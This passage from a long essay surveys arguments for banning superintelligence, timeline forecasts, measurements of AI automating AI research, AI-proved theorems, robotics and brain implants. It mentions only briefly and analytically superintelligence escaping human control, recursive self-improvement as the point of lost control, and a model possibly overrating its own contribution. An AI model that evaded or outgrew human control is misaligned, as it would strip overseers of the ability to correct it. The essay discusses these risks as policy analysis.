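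Aguirre does not think such AI is bound to be built, but he thinks its unchecked development would "almost inevitably" lead to the replacement of humans. Vinge held nearly the reverse, that people cannot prevent the singularity but can influence how it begins. If Aguirre is right, the important choice comes before anyone builds a superintelligence, because good management afterwards would be too late.

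His institute also organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to remain in force until two conditions are met:

- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in"

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". An early commentary, *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, counted 32,214 signers. The statement's website later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the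 Duke of Sussex and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, no earlier open letter on AI safety had attracted such a broad group.

The demand is narrower than a general pause. According to the early commentary, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect the rest of AI development, because it would cover only steps with a substantial chance of leading directly to superintelligence. But somebody would have to judge which steps those are, and if Good was right about an intelligence explosion, the decisive step might look like routine research. The statement also doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or how anyone would measure public support. This vagueness probably helped attract such different signers, but a law would need to be more exact.

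Aguirre (2026) made more specific proposals in his *Statement* on the UN General Assembly, issued during the meeting in September. He called for licences before companies develop or release AI systems, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement. He said that the week's speeches should end any belief that an AI dystopia is inevitable. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published in November, he urged Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improving AI and to press for a law that would make its competitors stop too. By asking for the law, he concedes something to Vinge, since it would be unnecessary if one company's restraint were enough.

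### Refusal or adaptation?

These writers agree that people are responsible for what happens, but they disagree about how near the danger is and what to do about it.

| View | What is coming | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Lanier | Huge and sudden changes, for which people are responsible | Stop treating technology as autonomous |
| Joy | Technologies that could end humanity this century | Give up the most dangerous research |
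| Narayanan and Kapoor | Large changes over decades | Control how AI is used and reform institutions |
| Aguirre | AI smarter than humans, perhaps soon | Refuse to build it |

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the belief in near superintelligence into three parts: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then transform the world very quickly. Aguirre's sense of urgency depends mostly on the first two. Narayanan and Kapoor object to all three and consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. Kapoor and colleagues add that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share its determinism, because they focus on slowing the technology and neglect everything between a capable machine and a changed society.

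That is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks capability alone determines the outcome, but it does not answer Aguirre's worry that a superintelligence could get around the institutions that are supposed to slow it down. Clinical trials delay a drug company because the company obeys the law and cannot sell the drug without them.

Both sides also have to consider the cost of being wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal. Suppose that an unnecessary ban would do harm B, that a failure to ban a dangerous superintelligence would do harm S, and that q is the probability that such a superintelligence would otherwise arrive. A ban that works is then worth having if

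q · S > (1 − q) · B.

If S is 20 times B, this is true when q is above 1/21, or about 5%. A person can therefore think Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right and still support a ban. But the calculation assumes the ban works, and a ban that failed could do harm B without preventing harm S.

The two sides moved closer together in 2026, when both singled out recursive self-improvement as the point at which people could lose control. Narayanan wants to regulate it, while Aguirre wants to halt it.

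### Who is "humanity"?

The most serious objection to the view that people decide is that neither "people" nor "humanity" is a body that can make decisions. Sutton based his case for succession partly on this point. In practice, a few rival companies and governments decide. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes President Trump telling the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". That September, as Aguirre noted, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. A teacher in Peru has no vote in the White House or on the board of an AI company, so it makes little practical difference to her whether technology has a course of its own or a few hundred people in California choose one.

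One reply is that separate parties can make a decision together, as countries do when they agree on treaties. A rule about superintelligence would have to bind only those able to build it, and there are so few leading companies that a few governments could regulate them all. But this is a stronger answer to the worry that nobody can decide than to the worry that too few people do. If two governments settled the matter between them, most people would still have no say.

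Under Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, more people have control. If the effects of AI depend on how schools, courts and employers use it, millions of people have some influence over those effects without needing to agree on a single plan. But their influence is unequal. An employer can choose whether to use AI in hiring, while a job applicant usually has to accept that choice. And a school that rejects a chatbot does not stop a laboratory from training the next model.

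Campaigners for a ban have tried to build public consent into their demands. The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets two conditions. "Safely and controllably" is about whether people can control machines, and "public buy-in" is about whether the public has a say in what the builders do. A company could meet the first condition but not the second by building a superintelligence that obeyed it perfectly. The institute and its allies went further in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose supporters include trade unions, Christian groups and the Progressive Democrats of America. In the version on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, a section on keeping humans in charge comes before one on avoiding the concentration of power.

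Such coalitions are evidence that concern about AI crosses political lines, but they cannot represent humanity either. The 71,390 signers are self-selected and amount to about one in every 115,000 people. A fair test of public support would need elections, referendums or representative surveys in many countries, including those with no AI companies.

Aguirre's later essay, *Control Inversion*, answers with an argument aimed at the few who do decide. He argues that superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it", so whoever built one would lose control along with everyone else. If the rivals believed this, they would have much less reason to want to win the race alone, and holding back together could become the better choice even for people who care nothing about the rest of humanity. The argument depends on superintelligence being uncontrollable. If a company or state could control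 one, the rivals would still have a reason to race, and most people would have no say in how the winner used it.

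## How far off it is: forecasts and measured progress

Forecasters have used "far off" to mean anything from a few decades to several centuries. In 2017, IEEE Spectrum asked a group of technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain, and their answers ranged from 2029 to four centuries away. Some of the older forecasts can now be checked against what happened, and AI companies now measure how much of their own research AI does.

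### The record of forecasts

| Who | Said in | What would arrive | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | Wrong |
| Moravec | 1988 | Computers powerful enough for human-level AI | 2010 | About right, on common estimates |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Four years left |
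| Moravec | 1999 | Robots with human intellectual abilities | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Marcus | 2017 | Machines that read and reason as fluently as people | 2037 to 2067 | Looks late for much of it |
| Hanson | 2017 | Computers as capable as brains | In about a century by copying brains, otherwise two to four centuries | Open, but its basis has weakened |

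Vinge renewed his forecast in 2008, on condition that no catastrophe intervened. Good's is the only forecast in the table that has clearly failed.

Moravec's forecast for 2010 was about hardware. He estimated the brain's raw computing power and extended the trend in computers until they matched it. In Zorpette and Horgan's report, Horgan similarly estimated that the brain performs 10 quadrillion operations a second, based on a quadrillion connections between brain cells, each carrying ten signals a second. Japan's K computer passed that rate in 2011. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told IEEE Spectrum that the figure might be a hundred times higher, and an American supercomputer reached that higher rate in 2022.

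Neither machine had human-level intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker had warned in the 2008 report that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust", and he was right that hardware is not enough without software. He also saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity, but processing power later turned out to be a large part of what language models needed.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of AI companies, thought in 2017 that the techniques of the time were too weak for hard problems in language and common sense. He expected it would be 20 to 50 years before machines could read, understand and reason about new situations as fluently as people. Nine years later, language models answer questions about documents they have never seen and prove new theorems. They still make mistakes that a careful reader would not, so his forecast has not failed outright.

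Hanson's two to four centuries came from a simple calculation. He had asked AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in twenty years, and they typically answered that they had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human level. At that rate, the whole distance takes

20 / 0.10 = 200 years, or 20 / 0.05 = 400 years.

This is a sensible way to avoid guessing, but it assumes a constant pace. Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance and is advancing by a quarter of a percentage point a year. The rest would take another 380 years at a steady pace, but only about 48 if the pace doubled every ten years. The forecast therefore depends much more on whether progress is speeding up than on how much remains.

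### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys give a broader picture than the forecasts of a few well-known people, though researchers who build AI are not necessarily good at predicting it. Each date below is the median year by which respondents thought the event had an even chance of happening.

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups, including much-cited AI authors | Machines can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
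| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | The same | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same survey | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

The median forecast moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT came out between the two. If one year's news can move the median that far, relying on the exact date would be unwise.

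The last two rows are even harder to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the researchers' dates are 69 years apart. Perhaps people think of a surgeon or a teacher when they hear "occupation" and of something narrower when they hear "task". People can therefore cite the same survey as expert support for either a near date (2047) or a distant one (2116).

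In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This supports a later date for AGI only if new approaches are slow to arrive.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, began surveying a panel of more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. The panel gave about a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Its median forecast gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

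The heads of AI companies expect human-level AI sooner. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". On 25 November Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind with him, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. By this he means an AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. Hassabis sets a higher bar. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Their dates are consistent, since a machine could meet Legg's standard a year or two before it met Hassabis's.

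Both men have a commercial interest in predicting a near date, but in 2011, long before his company released a chatbot, Legg was giving dates around 2028.

### Brooks's four tests in 2026

In 2008, Brooks thought any true AGI would need four abilities that children have. Machines now have two of them and arguably part of a third, but they clearly lack the fourth.

Machines have passed a two-year-old at recognizing objects, though the child still learns a new object from far fewer examples. In 2015 a Microsoft network sorted photographs into a thousand categories with an error rate of 4.9%, against about 5.1% for a trained person. In the same issue of IEEE Spectrum in which Brooks set his tests, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed showing a machine a picture and asking for a concise description. They wrote that no machine came close to managing it. Ordinary chatbots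 now do this with uploaded photographs. Koch and Tononi meant it as a test of consciousness, which few people would now accept, but it was a good test of image understanding.

Machines have also far surpassed the language ability of a four-year-old. In a 2025 Turing test by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at once. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a human persona, as the human 73% of the time. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that "not much about the world changed" when machines passed this milestone, which people had talked about for decades.

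Whether AI has the social understanding of an eight-year-old is harder to judge. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at spotting false beliefs and indirect requests, but struggled to recognise a faux pas, when someone says something hurtful without realising it. The tests used written stories, whereas an eight-year-old in a playground also has to read faces, judge when to join a game and remember yesterday's quarrel. In his mid-2026 review, Brooks still expected that no AI before 2030 would have even a mouse's ongoing existence, in which each day is different from the others.

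Machines fail the test of dexterity. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, while a conventional program worked out which faces to turn. The hand succeeded 60% of the time with a moderately scrambled cube and 20% with a fully scrambled one. In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed robots that folded laundry in real homes and made espresso on a professional machine. Practice had roughly halved their failures on some of the hardest tasks. This was real progress, but the robots used two-fingered grippers, and the company had trained them for those particular jobs. A six-year-old can button a coat, cut out a paper star and pick up an unfamiliar toy with the same hands.

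Brooks expects dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030, and he only hopes for them by 2040. He bases these dates on long experience building robots, not on a measured trend. But they fit the results so far, and the best robot hand is still visibly less dexterous than a child's.

By his own standard, then, there is no AGI yet, though the four tests did not turn out to be equally hard.

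### How much AI research AI does

Research on AI itself requires little dexterity because most of it happens on computers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of ability in this kind of work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) timed skilled people on 170 tasks in software and research, then found the task length at which each AI model succeeded in about half its attempts. A "three-hour" task is one that takes a skilled person three hours, however long the model takes.

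Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-2 could manage programming tasks that take a person two seconds, while GPT-5 could manage tasks that take about three hours. GPT-2 came out in 2019 and GPT-5 in 2025, so task length grew 5,400-fold in six and a half years, doubling every six months or so. METR put the usual doubling time at about seven months, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026).

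Progress on broader tests has also sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two before. But METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), notes that progress has become harder to measure. A test gives little information about the best models once they pass nearly everything in it, and experts must spend days setting the human baseline for longer tasks.

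The AI companies can measure the work in their own laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often its agents finish the research tasks that people hand to them without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
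| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of this rise may have occurred because the researchers changed the mix of tasks over the period. People who learn what agents are good at will give them more of that work. The results also varied greatly with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

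OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team for three months' access to the best agents. But the same staff complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement. When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, which used an earlier set of figures, noted that high-level planning made up only a small part of the agents' work.

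*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of Anthropic's AI research its model Claude performs. Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude "led" 26% of this research in August, up from about 1% six months earlier. Claude leads a task when it does most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. The index relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a weakness because a model may overrate its own contribution.

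The 26% figure does not mean that research goes 26% faster or that people do 26% less, because an engineer who hands over a quarter of the work may spend much of the time saved on checking it. Counts of output also mislead. Anthropic reported earlier that its engineers were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but warned that this overstated the gain in productivity.

### Has AI research sped up?

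METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic assessing how much the company's AI research and development had sped up. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) drew on company data and interviews with about fifteen employees. Its central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, the pace without that help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

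The "twice as fast" estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. But METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

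*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and notes that METR found no clear bottleneck. Both observations are fair, but the extrapolation starts from a number that might be 1.1, and from tasks with clear answers. A summary of the same assessment by the nonprofit Globaia adds that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) did consider it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July.

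OpenAI's staff complained most about judgement, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of it. It gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Contestants only designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each contestant had 40 hours on one powerful chip. If the best expert needed 20 hours to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2.

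The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores in the same experiment, regardless of how quickly each contestant reached them. By that measure, the best models' performance had doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. The models were therefore getting faster at matching experts, but their progress beyond expert level had not sped up. This matters because an intelligence explosion would require models to keep finding improvements after the easy ones run out.

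Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for originality and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. Of the experts' submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified one, so the experts had invented nothing either. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little for either a person or a model to produce a new idea.

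The problems were also tidier than real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant, but it was in the expected direction. The models also did not have to choose any of the eight problems, and deciding what is worth working on is a large part of a researcher's skill.

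They then put their doubling time into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They rightly call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. It assumes that a three-month doubling time measured over less than a year will continue in much larger and messier projects.

### Theorems

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence of what AI can do at the frontier of research, because computers can check a proof line by line. Several major results came within a few weeks in late 2026.

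| Date | Result | Whose AI |
|---|---|---|
| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers | People working with AI |
| 23 November | Proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem | Anthropic, then OpenAI |
| 2 December | Counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, on operators in infinite-dimensional space | Anthropic |
| 2 December | Proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory | Google DeepMind |
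| 4 December | Disproof of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions | OpenAI |

In IEEE Spectrum's 2017 survey, Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson, suggested that machines might lack human traits such as ingenuity and innovation for a long time. Mathematicians had worked on VP ≠ VNP since the late 1970s, and settling such a question seems to require ingenuity, regardless of how a machine does it internally.

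AI also produces wrong proofs, though errors in mathematics, at least, come to light quickly. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on 6 October. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

People had already stated all five problems. Hassabis's test with general relativity would require a machine to find the right question itself, because nobody had written it down in 1911. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accepted that AI could solve major problems, but said that solving them was only a proxy for understanding. That is a good reason for mathematicians to object to AI companies' priorities, but a weaker reason to think that human-level AI is distant, because most human professionals don't pose great new questions either.

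### Robots, jobs and GDP

Change has been much slower outside laboratories and offices. Brooks's former company iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, but no robot has yet proved able to handle the stairs and clutter of an ordinary house. Brooks knows of no robot demonstration that works repeatedly for even one task in caring for old people, such as helping someone out of bed.

Driverless taxis are further along. Waymo served five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Brooks points out that its cars still depend on people, including remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light and casual workers who close doors that passengers leave open. This dependence limits how cheaply the service can grow.

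Excluding robot vacuum cleaners, factories use far more robots than homes do. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, 9% more than in 2023. At that rate, the number doubles every eight years.

AI's effect on the economy is visible mainly in construction. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock-market boom. These gains come from spending on AI and would be much the same if the AI turned out to be useless. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". For comparison, Hanson said in 2017 that the economy might double every month once computers were as capable as brains.

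Coast FM reported in February that British and American employment statistics showed little sign of an effect from AI. But in November the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicted, mostly because employers had slowed hiring. They name AI as a possible cause, but hiring can slow for many reasons.

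Very capable AI could have only a small effect on GDP. Suppose AI did a tenth of all the work in an economy at no cost, and the people it replaced moved to the other nine-tenths. Output would rise to at most 1/0.9 of its previous level, an increase of about 11%. Spread over ten years, that is about 1% a year, which is large by the standards of economic history but easy to miss in any one year's figures. GDP is therefore a poor early warning of human-level AI. It is a better measure of whether existing AI has transformed people's lives, which AI has not done so far.

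### Human-level AI soon, a changed world later?

The results in language, mathematics and AI research count strongly against forecasts that put human-level intellectual ability a century or more away. Hanson's calculation depended on a steady pace of progress, but the pace has increased. Marcus doubted the techniques of 2017, but larger systems built on the same basic methods have done much of what he thought they could not. Anyone who defends a date after 2100 has to explain which intellectual ability will take that long, and why machines will not acquire it as they did the others.

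The same results do not show that human-level AI will arrive by 2029. In October, agents at OpenAI failed to finish about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. AI that does a day's work well may also be bad at planning a year's work. Hassabis and Legg could easily be wrong by five or ten years, but human-level AI would still not be distant in the sense that Brooks or Hanson meant.

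A longer wait is easier to defend if human-level AI has to include a capable body, or if the singularity means a change in everyday life. Measures of physical ability and everyday change move on a different timescale.

| What is growing | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of the best models at designing experiments | 3 months |
| Length of software tasks that AI can complete | About 7 months |
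| Final scores of the best models on the same research problems | 14.6 months |
| Industrial robots in use | About 8 years |

These quantities are too different to compare exactly, but no plausible correction would close a gap between months and years. Brooks's argument that deployment takes decades therefore holds up much better than his dates for machine intelligence.

Better AI could speed up the slow measures too. If machines did the research, they might work out how to build a capable robot hand well before 2040. But factories would still have to produce the robots. At half a million household robots a year, roughly the number of industrial robots that companies installed in 2024, supplying each of America's 130 million or so households would take 260 years. If output grew by 50% every year, it would take about twelve. So even if a forecast that AI will match human intellect before 2030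 is right, many homes could still lack a useful robot in 2035.

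## Can people keep pace by joining with machines?

If AI reaches human level within the next decade or so, people who hope to keep up by merging with it will have to use implants available now or soon. Brooks's claim that merged people would always be a step ahead also assumes that a person and a machine together outperform the machine alone. Researchers can now test both ideas, because dozens of people live with brain implants and many experiments have compared human-AI teams with AI alone.

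### The case for merging

In 2017 Kurzweil told IEEE Spectrum that merging with machines was "our best strategy" for keeping AI beneficial. He did not think it mattered much whether the machines were inside or outside the body, though he expected them to move inside as they shrank. By that standard, anyone with a smartphone has begun to merge, but smartphones don't make people think faster, so merging in this loose sense is not enough to keep pace.

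Sam Altman argued in *The Merge* (2017) that a merger between humans and machines is "probably our best-case scenario". He wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, and that a merger would put humans and machines on one team. Otherwise, people might turn out to be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

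Altman's argument holds only if joining minds or bodies also joins interests. Yet humans belong to one species and still fight wars, and a chip in the brain does not give its owner and an AI the same goals. Altman thought the merger had already begun with phones and social media, whose algorithms he found very hard to resist. But a closer link to those algorithms could give them even more influence over him.

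Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to speed up communication between people and machines. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes the company's vision as more bandwidth, or a faster flow of information, between people and machines, leading to symbiosis with AI. Musk has often complained that people can enter information into a phone only as fast as their thumbs can type. He thinks the brain could communicate faster if the body didn't limit it.

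Altman has since co-founded a company with a similar aim, Merge Labs, which raised $252 million in January 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026), investors expect AI to become so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Merge Labs plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes. OpenAI, which also invested, wrote in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that AI would help such devices work out what people intend from "limited and noisy signals". Merge Labs has no product yet, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* describes its work as early research.

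### From electrode to word

The best-documented speech implant belongs to a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He is paralysed, and few people can understand his speech. In 2023 surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe how the system turns his attempts to speak into text:

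1. Each electrode measures the voltage around it 30,000 times a second, which is often enough to catch the brief electrical spikes that brain cells use as signals.
2. A computer removes noise and reduces the recording to 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds. For each electrode, one number counts spikes and another measures the strength of the signal.
3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns these numbers into probabilities for silence and for each of the 39 speech sounds of American English.
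4. Language models find the most likely words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000.
5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthesiser can read them out in a voice like the one he had before his illness.

The system detects the commands his brain sends to his lips, tongue and jaw, so he has to try to speak. It does not read his thoughts in general.

Language models can correct many misheard sounds because English is predictable. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. But *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* puts the figure for real English text at only 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter, because the earlier letters make the next one much easier to predict.

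### Restoring speech and exceeding it

The man used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He communicated almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute. He had previously communicated at 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse, or 6.8 with the help of people who had learned to interpret his speech.

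Earlier implants had reached such speeds, but with many more errors. Stanford Medicine (2023) reported that Pat Bennett, who also has ALS, reached 62 words a minute, more than three times the previous record. A review, *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (2026), gives the error rates for her system and for another that also animated a face on a screen.

| Speech implant | Words a minute | Words wrong |
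|---|---|---|
| Bennett's | 62 | 23.8% |
| With an animated face | 78 | 25% |
| Card and colleagues, silent attempts at speech | 49.7 | 3.5% |
| Card and colleagues, attempts with voice | 30.6 | Under 1% |

The results from Card and colleagues in the table come from tests in which the man repeated sentences from a screen. Everyday conversation was harder. He marked 53.3% of his own sentences as exactly right, corrected another 12.9%, and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. He judged strictly, counting "cats" for "cat" as a mistake.

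Several groups made progress on brain implants in late 2026. In September, the implant maker Paradromics (2026) announced that a woman in Michigan had used its fully implanted, wireless device to speak in her own words, including on the phone to her grandchildren. In November, the Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reported that researchers had turned a man's brain signals directly into intelligible speech, and that a trained singer who had lost her voice had sung a scale. Neuralink has worked with more than 30 participants. As Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, American regulators have allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, which can support an application for approval, but have not approved the implant.

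All of these devices restore lost abilities. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists trials for people with paralysis or severe speech loss, and a future trial for people with severely impaired vision. A healthy person talks at about 150 words a minute, so 56 is a large gain for someone who could manage 6 or 7 but would be a loss for most people.

An implant does not always beat a simpler device. The man in Card's study selected large squares on a screen at 2.59 bits per second with an eye tracker, compared with 1.67 with his implant. With small squares, the implant was far better, at 2.90 compared with 0.80 for the eye tracker.

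These implants also do not put AI inside anyone's mind. The implant of Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, sends signals out so that he can move a cursor, and any AI runs on a computer elsewhere, although Vance's LIFE magazine article *The Merge* describes him as having AI "fused right into his brain". According to the 2026 review, speech implants likewise send nothing back to the brain, so users learn the result by looking and listening, as everyone else does.

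Ultrasound could one day connect people to machines without electrodes in the brain, but it is slow. It detects changes in blood volume, which lag one to two seconds behind the activity of brain cells, according to *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026). A person talking normally says two to five words in that time. Zhang describes two-way ultrasound systems as still at the proof-of-concept stage.

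### Is the link or the brain the limit?

Musk's argument holds only if the brain has much more to express than the mouth or fingers can convey. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second, whatever the person is doing.

Zheng and Meister measure the information rate of human behavior by counting only choices that affect the result. How hard a typist presses a key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. At about 1 bit per character, that is 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, that the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. That is also about 10 bits, because log₂ 1,000 is about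 10. The senses take in about a billion bits a second.

The same method works for a speech implant. At 56 words a minute, the man with ALS produces

56 × 5 / 60 ≈ 4.7 letters a second,

which is between 4.7 and 7 bits a second, depending on whether a letter carries 1.0 or 1.5 bits. The table uses the lower figure throughout.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Head-controlled mouse | 6.3 | 0.5 |
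| Speech implant at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary speech | 150 | 12.5 |

The figure for ordinary speech, about 13 bits a second, is close to a direct measurement. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) calculated it by using a language model to measure how predictable each word was in recorded English conversations.

The link still limits how fast the man with ALS can communicate, and a better one could make him more than two and a half times as fast. Beyond that, the limit would probably be his brain. His electrodes already take 7.7 million measurements a second, from which the system gets about 5 bits of speech a second. A thousand times as many electrodes might reduce the errors but would not give him more to say. Jiang repeats Zheng and Meister's half-joking remark that typing through an extremely advanced Neuralink might eventually be about as fast as making a phone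 call.

Jiang expects worthwhile gains at first and much smaller ones later. Better implants can bypass damaged nerves, make fewer errors and guess a word before the user finishes it. But a word can also become active in the brain when someone reads silently, or considers saying it but decides not to. Users therefore have to confirm what they mean, which takes time. Software that skipped this step would be faster, but it would partly decide what they said.

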